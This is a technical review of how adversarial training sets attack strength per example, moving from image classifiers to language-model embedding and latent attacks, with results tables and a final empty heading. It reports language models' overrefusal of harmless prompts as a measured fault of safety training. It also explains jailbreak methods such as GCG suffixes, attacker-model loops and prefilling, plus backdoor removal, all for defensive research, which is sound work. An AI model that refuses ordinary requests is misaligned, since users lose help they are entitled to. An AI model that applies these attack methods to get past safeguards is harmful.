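# Setting attack strength per example in adversarial training of language models

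## What does attack strength mean for a language model?

An attack alters a machine-learning model's inputs to make it fail. Adversarial training makes the model more robust by attacking it during training and teaching it to behave well on the altered inputs. The method comes from image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to see can lead a classifier to mistake one object for another. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. A related threat is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a message or web page to override those of the developer or user.

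Anyone running adversarial training must choose how strong to make the attacks. A model learns little from attacks it already withstands, but attacks that are too strong may teach it only to refuse anything that looks suspicious. The trainer can keep the strength fixed, change it over time, or set it for each training example.

### The min-max objective

The usual formulation nests one optimisation problem inside another. In the notation of Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, it is

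$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the output the trainer wants for it. The model $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. The attack may make any alteration $\delta$ in the set $T(x)$ to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The inner step searches for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer step changes the weights to lower the average loss ($\mathbb{E}$) on those worst cases. The search then starts again, because the updated model has different weak points.

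Attack strength in this formula depends on the size of $T(x)$ and on how thoroughly the search explores it, since nobody solves the inner problem exactly. A brief search of a large set can produce a weaker attack than a thorough search of a small one.

For language models, the attack usually searches for an alteration that makes one particular harmful answer, $\hat{y}$, more likely. The outer update then raises the probability of a safe answer and lowers that of $\hat{y}$. Xhonneux and colleagues used the same one-line refusal as the safe answer to every harmful prompt, and a model can satisfy such an objective by refusing every request in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues, who built an earlier method called R2D2, had already found that they needed to add a utility loss, which rewards normal answers to normal requests.

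### Three kinds of training attack

The oldest kind of attack on language models changes the text itself. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical token attack adds a suffix of extra tokens to the prompt. The best-known example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which improves a suffix by repeatedly replacing single tokens. Its strength depends on the length of the suffix and the number of search steps. The search is slow because the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that one GCG attack in R2D2 training takes about 128 times as much computation as one of their own attacks.

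Their own are continuous attacks. Before a language model processes a token it converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a continuous attack shifts those numbers directly. A latent attack does the same to the activations of the model's inner layers. The shifted numbers need not match any real words, so no user could type such an attack, but a computer can find one quickly by following the gradient:

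$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big[\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big]$$

At step $t$ the attack moves every number by the step size $\alpha$, in the direction that makes the harmful answer likelier. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls the result back inside the perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the largest shift allowed. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) analyses a version that applies this limit to each token's embedding separately. It also proves, for a much simplified transformer, that a larger training radius goes with a smaller upper bound on the error under suffix attacks. This gives some reason to think strength in embedding space carries over to attacks made of words.

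An attack's strength depends on its radius, number of steps and step size together, so quoting one alone can mislead. Ten steps of size 0.001 can change each number in an embedding by at most 0.01, whatever the radius. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps and a radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's magnitude. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) set the radius to infinity, which in practice left the number of steps as the limit on strength and meant one fewer setting to tune.

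The third kind of attack is a prompt written by another language model. An attacker model drafts a prompt, the target model answers, a judge model scores the answer, and the attacker revises its prompt based on the score. More queries or a more skilled attacker make this attack stronger. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested four such attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with up to 25 attempts per request. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

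### Strength and difficulty

A trainer can specify all of these settings before the attack begins. Difficulty is an outcome, measured by how often the attack beats the current model, and the same settings can be much more successful on one task than on another. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models that they had trained for simple classification tasks. They gave GCG ten search steps against a spam filter but only two against a model that compares the lengths of two words, because a common setting would have pushed the success rate towards 0% on some tasks or 100% on others. Difficulty also changes during training. Howe and colleagues report that an attack of unchanged strength "struggles to succeed at all" against a model that has been through several rounds of adversarial training.

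Attacker skill is relative in the same way. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, and drops quickly once the target is more capable. Capability is not the only factor, though. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning.

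How hard a single model is to attack varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the training attack gets 25 attempts at each of two harmful requests. The model complies with a request for help with a weapon on one attempt in a thousand, and with a request for a cruel joke about a colleague on one attempt in five. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 2.5% for the weapon request and 99.6% for the joke. The same problem arises with continuous attacks. If breaking the model's refusal takes a shift of 0.02 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, a radius of 0.05 is larger than necessary for the first and too small for the second.

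These numbers are invented, but real prompts also differ. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 hazardous requests, first plainly and then using eleven kinds of jailbreak. With the jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crime but fell slightly for sexual content, from 20.3% to 17.7%. The automated scoring makes many errors, so the exact values are unreliable, but the contrast between the two topics is large.

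### Fixed, scheduled and per-example strength

The symbol $\epsilon_{i,t}$ denotes the strength of the attack on example $i$ at time $t$ in training, and could equally stand for a number of steps or queries. Under fixed strength, it is the same constant for every example and time. Xhonneux and colleagues fix strength by choosing a radius for each model and using it for every prompt. The search still finds a different $\delta$ for each prompt, so the attacks differ even though their budget is the same.

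Scheduled strength depends only on $t$ and is set in advance. Howe and colleagues increased the number of GCG steps linearly from 8 to 64 over the rounds of training to compensate for the model's growing resistance, using the same number for every example in a round. The schedule doesn't adjust to how training is going, so if the model becomes resistant sooner than expected, the attacks stay too weak until the number of steps has risen enough.

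With per-example strength, the value also depends on $i$, according to how well the model resists attacks on that example. The idea predates its use on language models. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of work on images, describes methods that give each picture its own radius, because some pictures lie much closer than others to the line where the classifier changes its answer.

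An adaptive schedule is any rule that sets training difficulty based on the model's current behaviour. It may adjust all examples together or each one separately. For instance, a schedule of the first kind might add attack steps to every example once the model withstands the current number. Researchers also use "adaptive" for several other things, three of which need to be distinguished.

One way to adapt adversarial training is to change the attack on an example, by giving it a larger radius or more steps. Another is to choose which examples to train on. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Birrell, 2026) keeps the attack the same and gives harder examples more weight in the update. In one version, the weight grows exponentially with the example's loss. Howe and colleagues set attack strength by a schedule and also sampled recent and high-loss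 attacks more often from a growing pool. A single training run can therefore combine scheduled strength with selective sampling and still not set strength per example. The last way is to train the attacker, so that its weights change as it learns which attacks work. When the attacker and defender learn against each other at the same time, this is called self-play.

If the attack on some prompt always fails, showing that prompt to the model more often adds little, because the model already refuses. Only a stronger attack or a better attacker will find the weakness, if there is one. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is a test attack that someone revises after studying the defended model.

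### Counting successes and refusals

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, is the common measure of both difficulty and a finished model's robustness. Papers differ in what they count as one attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions: the average over all attempts at a request, success if any of $N$ attempts works, and success if any of several types of attack works. The choice can dominate the result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and GCG 31%. The jailbreak had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 prompts from a Llama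 2 model, with high randomness and no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. Some of the prompts, which were supposed to be harmful, asked for things like dating-app tips.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was harmful. Because people are slow, this is usually done by an automated judge, either a trained classifier or a general chat model with grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares both kinds with human votes on 596 answers. The classifier flagged 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three chat models flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, so the same answers would yield very different success rates depending on the judge. Comparisons can be unfair even when a judge is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in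 which two models both have a true harmful rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts harmful answers for one model and undercounts them for the other. Such errors can also affect training when a method sets difficulty by a judged score, such as the harmful rate, which is the share of a model's sampled answers to one prompt that a judge rates harmful.

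Even with a perfect judge, ASR doesn't measure whether a model still answers harmless requests. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, the best possible score. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe." Three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These models may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of what it asks for, but the data can't rule out that they failed to understand the disguised request or that the answers were misjudged.

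Overrefusal tests measure this fault with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe counterparts to catch models that agree to everything. An early Llama 2 chat model with its original standing instructions fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including a question about where to buy a can of coke. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 safe prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones. About 1,000 of these form a hard subset, and the benchmark adds 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, the ranking by refusal of toxic prompts and the ranking by refusal of safe ones correlated at 0.89, so models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones.

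Cui and colleagues consider XSTest too easy for newer models, but it still shows the effects of adversarial training. When Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against continuous attacks on its embeddings, GCG's success rate fell from 39% to 4%, but compliance with XSTest's safe prompts also fell, from 66% to 46%. The model's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.7%, so anyone who checked only attack success and general ability would have missed the drop in compliance.

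## How did image classifiers come to have a separate strength for each example?

In the late 2010s, researchers usually trained a robust image classifier by attacking every picture with the same perturbation radius. Most of them worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The usual radius of 8 lets an attack change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8 levels. Training at this radius makes a classifier much harder to fool, but it also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures it classifies correctly. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, reported drops of up to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

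Balaji and colleagues blamed the single radius. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer for every picture within ε of a training picture, which makes sense only if all those pictures belong to the same class. They show a photograph of a bird that has pictures of deer within a radius of 8. A classifier that answered "bird" throughout that region would misclassify those deer. Other photographs are so far from any class boundary that they stay recognisable under much larger changes, so a radius of 8 is needlessly small for them. The researchers support this with a selection of striking pictures, but they do not count how many training images have the problem.

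An earlier method, *MAT* (2017), mixed attacks of several strengths into one training set but did not fit them to individual pictures. Balaji's team and a group at the Canadian institute Borealis AI then independently gave each picture its own radius.

### Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training

Ideally, an image's radius $\epsilon_i$ would be as large as possible without including images of another class. Nobody knows that radius in advance, so Balaji and colleagues estimate it from the attacks that the classifier withstands.

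Training starts with a warm-up of five or ten epochs (passes through the training data), depending on the network, during which every picture has a radius of 8. An untrained classifier guesses at random, so without the warm-up nearly every attack would succeed and the radii would shrink immediately. Leaving out the warm-up on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.6% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 38.1%.

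After the warm-up, the method tests each picture once per epoch. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the same step-by-step search that continuous attacks on language models use. The first test attack has a slightly larger radius than the current one, $\epsilon_i+\gamma$. If the classifier still answers correctly, that larger radius becomes the candidate, $c_i$. If it fails there but withstands an attack at $\epsilon_i$, the candidate is the current radius. If it fails both times, the candidate is $\epsilon_i-\gamma$. The stored radius then moves part of the way towards the candidate:

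$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\epsilon_i + \beta\,c_i$$

On CIFAR-10 the team set $\gamma$ to 1.9 and $\beta$ to 0.1, so a radius can change by at most 0.19 per epoch. The classifier then trains on an attack at the new radius, or on the unaltered picture if it gets that picture wrong.

Suppose that the classifier withstands attacks on three photographs up to radii of 5, 9 and 14, and that these limits stay put.

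| Photograph | Withstands up to | After warm-up | 1 epoch later | 2 epochs later | 3 epochs later | Final radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 5 | 8 | 7.81 | 7.62 | 7.43 | 4.96, after 16 epochs |
| Cat | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ship | 14 | 8 | 8.19 | 8.38 | 8.57 | 12.18, after 22 epochs |

The bird's radius falls until attacks stop succeeding. The cat's radius stays at 8, because the classifier withstands an attack of 8 but not one of 9.9. The ship's radius stops at 12.18, since the next test would use 14.08. In real training, the limits move as the network changes. In the team's run, the average radius settled at around 11, and a person would often find the pictures with small radii ambiguous too.

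The testing requires one or two extra attacks per picture in every epoch. To make this practical on ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues used a weaker attack for the tests than for training. They also set a minimum radius of 4, so every picture was still attacked.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, setting a separate strength for each example raised clean accuracy to 87.3%, from 83.2% under ordinary adversarial training. Robust accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier still gets right under attack, fell from 42.4% to 41.2% against PGD with 1,000 steps. The trade-off was much larger on ImageNet, where the ordinary method trained at a fixed radius of 16. For the largest network, clean accuracy rose from 57.3% to 67.4%, and accuracy against attacks of radius 8 rose from 54.8% to 59.3%, but accuracy against attacks of radius 16 fell from 40.4% to 27.9%. Someone who expects mostly weak attacks might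 accept that loss.

### Other rules for setting the strength

Max-margin training, the Borealis method, trains on attacks at the point where the classifier fails, whereas Balaji's rule keeps them within what the classifier can already withstand. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines a picture's margin as the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. The method attacks a picture with PGD, then searches along the line between the original and the attacked version for the point where the classifier's answer changes. Training on that point pushes the decision boundary away from the picture, so the next attack must go further, until the margin reaches a chosen limit.

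Ding and colleagues also explain why training at a fixed radius can leave some pictures with small margins. If the radius exceeds a picture's margin, an update can lower the loss at the edge of the permitted region without moving the boundary further from the picture. They measured the margins of 500 training pictures by straight-line distance instead of the largest change to any one value. After fixed-radius training, 37.8% of the pictures had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training.

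Friendly adversarial training uses the same radius for every example but varies the number of attack steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stop PGD as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, or up to three steps later. Images that are harder to attack therefore get more steps, up to the full number. As the classifier becomes more robust, attacks need more steps to succeed, so the training attacks strengthen without a schedule. The method also saves computation because many attacks end early.

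Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, argue that the weakest successful attacks carry too little information to make a model robust. They also object to using the model being trained to determine when an attack has gone far enough, because earlier attacks have already shaped its decision boundary. They instead train a second classifier head only on unaltered pictures and use it to measure how far an attack has overshot. The method then shrinks or enlarges the picture's radius for the next epoch, up to a preset maximum.

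All of these methods have to attack a picture before they know how strong its attack should be. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, skip the search and calculate the radius from the classifier's confidence on the unaltered picture:

$$\epsilon_i = 8\,e^{\alpha d_i}, \qquad d_i = p(\text{correct class}) - p(\text{likeliest wrong class})$$

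With $\alpha = 0.58$, their setting for CIFAR-10, the radius is 14.3 for a picture that the classifier gets right with full confidence and 4.5 for one it gets wrong with full confidence. It stays at 8 for a picture on which the classifier is evenly split. The formula applies only in the last 30 of 110 epochs, after a first phase with a uniform radius of 4.

A global ε schedule, which changes the radius for all pictures together, can provide some of the same benefit. When Ding and colleagues trained at a fixed radius of 24, accuracy ended up at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. When they raised the radius steadily from zero to 24 over 50 epochs, the classifier reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% against attacks of radius 8. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) combines a global schedule with a separate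 radius for each picture. A rising schedule sets the maximum radius for all pictures, and a search then moves each attacked picture back towards the original until it is only a small, fixed amount past the class boundary. The search requires more predictions from the network but no further attacks. Other researchers fit the step size to each picture to prevent the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training.

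### Results under stronger tests

Most of the early evidence came from PGD, the kind of attack the classifiers had trained against. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built a harder test called AutoAttack. It runs four different attacks and counts the classifier as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. Of 49 published models, all but one were less robust than their developers had reported.

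The max-margin model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from a reported 47.2% to 41.4%. An ordinary adversarially trained model from 2018 scored 44.0%, and another, whose training was stopped early to avoid overfitting, scored 53.4%. The max-margin model's measured robustness depended heavily on which loss the attack used. Its accuracy was 50.1% against an attack that used the standard training loss and 41.7% against one that used a different loss. The 2018 model scored almost the same against both, at 44.8% and 44.3%.

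These models came from different groups and differed in more than their radii. Fakorede and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training both kinds on the same network. The max-margin model did slightly better than the ordinary one under PGD (57.1% against 56.1%) but much worse under AutoAttack (44.5% against 51.9%). The choice of baseline also matters. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) points to benchmark results in which ordinary training, stopped early, matched almost all of the improvements proposed up to then.

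Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation and a remedy in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*. Once attacks of a fixed radius have become too weak for the classifier, further training makes it better at resisting weak attacks but worse at resisting strong ones. In their experiments, an ordinary model's score under AutoAttack fell from 48.2% at its best point in training to 42.9% at the end.

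Their method fixes how much damage an attack must do instead of how far it may go. For each picture it looks for an attack that satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\;\ge\;\rho$$

while raising the loss as little as possible beyond the threshold $\rho$. The search starts at a radius of zero, so a picture whose loss is already high enough gets no attack at all. Otherwise the search widens the radius by 2 levels, takes up to three PGD steps, and repeats this until the loss reaches $\rho$ or the radius reaches a cap. A threshold of 1.5 means pushing the classifier's probability for the correct class down to about 22%. Training failed to converge with thresholds above 2.2, which corresponds to 11%, barely more than a random guess would give.

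Compared with ordinary training, this rule weakens the attacks on fragile pictures and can strengthen those on sturdy ones. Yu and colleagues tested the two changes separately, and the results help explain what went wrong with the earlier methods. Weakening alone raised clean accuracy by about one point and left PGD accuracy almost unchanged, but it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.2% to 45.5%. In tests with PGD alone, it would have looked like an improvement. Strengthening alone, with a cap of 14 and a threshold of 1.7, raised AutoAttack accuracy to 48.9%.

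The table shows results on CIFAR-10 against test attacks with a radius of about 8. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary adversarial training and the second is for the method. The max-margin and vulnerability-aware figures are from Fakorede and colleagues, and the rest are from each method's developers. Networks and settings differ, so only the change within a row is informative.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Test attack |
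|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Adaptive | 83.2 → 87.3 | 42.4 → 41.2 | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| Friendly, training radius 8 | 87.3 → 89.3 | 45.8 → 46.1 | PGD, 20 steps |
| Max-margin | 86.2 → 86.3 | 51.9 → 44.5 | AutoAttack |
| Vulnerability-aware | 86.2 → 86.8 | 51.9 → 54.2 | AutoAttack |
| Loss threshold, weakening only | 82.0 → 83.0 | 48.2 → 45.5 | AutoAttack |
| Loss threshold, strengthening only | 82.0 → 76.4 | 48.2 → 48.9 | AutoAttack |

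The abstract of the journal version, *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2026), calls the gain over ordinary training substantial. That is generous given the preprint's numbers, where the best model gained less than a point under AutoAttack and lost almost six points of clean accuracy. The stronger result is at the end of training, when the model still scored 47.2%, more than four points above the ordinary one. Anyone who already stops training at the best point therefore has less to gain.

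Fakorede and colleagues report the best combination, with small gains in both columns. Their formula raises the radius above 8 for every picture that the classifier gets right, but the benefit seems to depend on which pictures get the stronger attacks. In Ding's experiments, doubling the fixed radius from 8 to 16 cut clean accuracy from 85.1% to 68.9% and did not improve robustness to attacks of radius 8. The long first phase at a radius of 4 may also account for some of Fakorede's gain.

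### Label invariance and output safety

Balaji argues for small radii because a large enough change to a picture alters its true class. The training target is right only as long as the altered picture still deserves its original label.

Refusal training has a different goal. If someone asks for help building a weapon, no change to the prompt makes it acceptable for the model to give the instructions, so it is right to lower the probability of the harmful answer at any attack radius. Label invariance therefore gives no reason to use a weaker attack on a harmful prompt.

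This makes Balaji's rule a poor one to copy for harmful prompts. The rule lowers the radius whenever an attack succeeds, whether or not the true class has changed. Some successful attacks on pictures do change the true class, but every successful attack on a harmful prompt is a failure of the model. If a shift of 0.02 is enough to break the refusal on some prompt, the rule would lower that prompt's radius to just under 0.02. The model would then train only on attacks it already withstands for the prompts where its defences are weakest. A loss threshold avoids this if the trainer sets it high enough, because the search continues until the attack does real damage.

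There is another reason to use small radii, unrelated to labels. Ding's classifier learned from attacks of radius 24 only when the radius grew to that size gradually, and a language model might also fail to learn from attacks that are far too strong for it. This is a reason to start with weak attacks, but it doesn't justify keeping a vulnerable prompt on them permanently.

The argument from labels still applies to harmless prompts. Suppose a trainer perturbs the question of how to kill a Python process and still rewards the usual helpful answer. A large enough shift could bring the question close to one about killing a person, for which that answer would be wrong. Using a small radius or leaving harmless prompts unperturbed guards against this.

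Harmless prompts also matter because they can lie close to harmful ones. Training rewards the model for refusing a shifted request, which is correct only while the request is still harmful. If a large shift moves a weapon request into a region that harmless questions occupy, the model learns to refuse there too, just as the classifier that learned "bird" over too wide a region would misclassify deer. Hu and colleagues measured a drop in compliance with safe prompts after training on embedding attacks. The drop is consistent with this explanation, but it could also come from rewarding refusals too heavily at any radius.

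A person can look at an altered picture of a bird and tell whether it now shows a deer, but can't judge a shifted embedding this way. The trainer therefore has to find the limit on attack strength indirectly, by checking which real, harmless prompts the model has begun to refuse.

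## How do language-model methods set the strength of embedding and latent attacks?

Researchers who attack embeddings or activations usually choose the radius, which limits the size of the perturbation, by trial and error. They try several radii on a model, keep the one that best balances safety and usefulness, and apply it to every prompt. Other settings also affect the strength of the attack during training, and some of them vary with the prompt.

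### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). In each batch of 64 examples, about one in eight is a harmful request and the rest are ordinary conversations. Each harmful request first gets a ten-step embedding attack, with the same radius and step size for every prompt. The update to the weights then minimises the sum of a toward loss, an away loss and a utility loss:

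$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The toward loss trains the model to give the refusal $y$, the away loss trains it not to give the harmful answer $\hat y$, and the utility loss trains it to give the usual answer $y_u$ to an ordinary message $x_u$, which is not attacked. The first two losses use the same shift $\delta$, although it was chosen only to make the harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues left a second attack, which would make the refusal less likely, for future work.

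On 40 test requests, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 5% for a small Gemma model and from 87.5% to 17.5% for Mistral 7B. These gains depend on the attacks used in training. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a related loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. CAT helped Mistral much less against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, lowering the success rate from 90% to 77.5%.

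### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* describes an earlier version, in which the attack pushed the model away from the right output but not toward any particular wrong one. Sheshadri and colleagues' attack pushes the model toward a specific harmful answer. In their tests, training with this targeted attack gave much better protection against GCG and against prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

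For a harmful request with refusal $c$ and harmful answer $r$, the attack and the model minimise mirror-image losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r\mid x,\delta) - \log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c\mid x,\delta) - \log\big(1-P(r\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

Unlike CAT's attack, this one is also optimised to suppress the refusal. The shift $\delta$ applies only to the prompt tokens. A third loss applies to harmless requests without an attack. For Llama 2, it rewards the reference answer. For Llama 3, it penalises any departure from the original model's output probabilities, an approach that better preserved the abilities of more capable models.

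To defend against jailbreaks, the researchers attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of models with 32 layers. To remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, they attacked layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They chose four roughly evenly spaced layers after trying other arrangements. They searched for the shifts at all four layers together, but each layer had its own radius. They chose the radius for every experiment by trying several values.

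In the jailbreak experiments, the researchers attacked both the embeddings and the latent activations. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training without attacks and 3.3% after training with both attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.9%, and the MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. This comparison doesn't show how much each attack contributed. The researchers report that LAT is hard to tune and that results depend on the data, the layers and the radius.

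He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, developed a cheaper version called LAT-ReFT. It freezes the model and trains a small correction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ picks out 64 directions, and the correction replaces the activation's values along them with new ones that $W$ and $b$ determine. To save more computation, the method finds its attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the feed-forward neurons removed, then applies them to the full model. Each training step takes on average 29.6% less computation than a step of standard LAT.

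The experiments by He and colleagues used classifiers, not chat models. On film reviews, GCG changed the answer of an undefended Llama 3.1 classifier 97% of the time, compared with 15% after LAT-ReFT and 2% after full LAT. Results also depended on where the correction was applied. In a smaller Pythia model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens. Corrections in very late layers worked poorly.

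### Radii and step counts

The table lists published settings. All the radii are straight-line distances, also called ℓ2 norms.

| Method | Model | Place of attack | Radius | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B | Embeddings | 0.05 × average embedding magnitude | 10 |
| CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Embeddings | 0.075 × average embedding magnitude | 10 |
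| CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues | Gemma 2B, Phi-3 Mini | Embeddings | 0.1 × average embedding magnitude (appendix: 0.3) | 10 |
| CAT, Fu and Wang | Six models, 2B to 8B | Embeddings | 0.05 | 10 |
| CAT, He and colleagues | Three classifiers | Embeddings | 0.05 | 10 |
| LAT, He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 4 | 1.0 | 8 |
| LAT, He and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | Layer 8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| LAT, He and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | Layer 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
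| LAT-ReFT, He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| LAT-ReFT, He and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | Layer 18 | 0.5 | 8 |
| LAT-ReFT, He and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | Layer 4 | 0.2 | 8 |

The listed radii aren't directly comparable, so an attack of radius 1.0 isn't necessarily twenty times as strong as one of radius 0.05. Even the entries of 0.05 don't all mean the same thing. Xhonneux and colleagues measure the radius as a share of the average embedding's magnitude, whereas Fu and Wang give it as an absolute distance. If a model's embeddings had an average magnitude of 0.2, an absolute radius of 0.05 would allow shifts of a quarter of that magnitude, five times as much as a relative radius of 0.05.

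An attack's measured strength also depends on the choice of norm. Suppose an embedding consists of 4,096 numbers and an attack changes each of them by 0.001. The attack's size is 0.001 if measured by the largest change to any number, but 0.064 if measured by straight-line distance. The strength a limit allows also depends on whether it applies to each token or to the whole prompt. Fu and Wang limit each token separately, so shifting 100 tokens by 0.05 each moves the whole prompt a straight-line distance of 0.5. He and colleagues write a single limit for the whole perturbation.

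Radii don't carry over between layers either, because the typical size of the activations varies from layer to layer. A shift in an early layer also passes through more of the network, which can amplify or dampen it. When LAT applies its four attacks at once, the effects of the shift at layer 8 are still present when the shift at layer 16 is added. Within one layer, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same radius can be small relative to the normal variation in one direction and large in another. Sheshadri and colleagues call the usual spherical limit "arguably unnatural" for this reason. In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they rescaled the directions before applying the limit. The model kept more of its general ability but forgot less, although they also changed which part of the model was trainable.

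Step counts are also hard to compare because step sizes differ. He and colleagues set the LAT step size to one-fifth of the radius, so an attack that moves in a straight line reaches the limit after five of its eight steps.

Attacks with the same radius, steps and layers can still differ greatly in strength. He et al. compared ways of choosing which quarter of the neurons to leave out of the copy of the model they attack. When they kept the neurons that most affected the loss, GCG later broke the trained Pythia classifier 33% of the time. When they left out neurons at random, it succeeded 95% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. Attacks on the copy with randomly removed neurons had little effect on the full model, so the classifier learned little from them.

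Copying a published radius to a new model is therefore risky. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, trained four chat models with the original LAT procedure and compared them with a defence that steers activations while the model runs. LAT reached higher peak safety on three of the four. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering was about as safe as LAT and preserved markedly more usefulness. An operator can also adjust steering strength after training, but has to retrain the model to correct a LAT radius that was too large.

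### The effect of a larger radius

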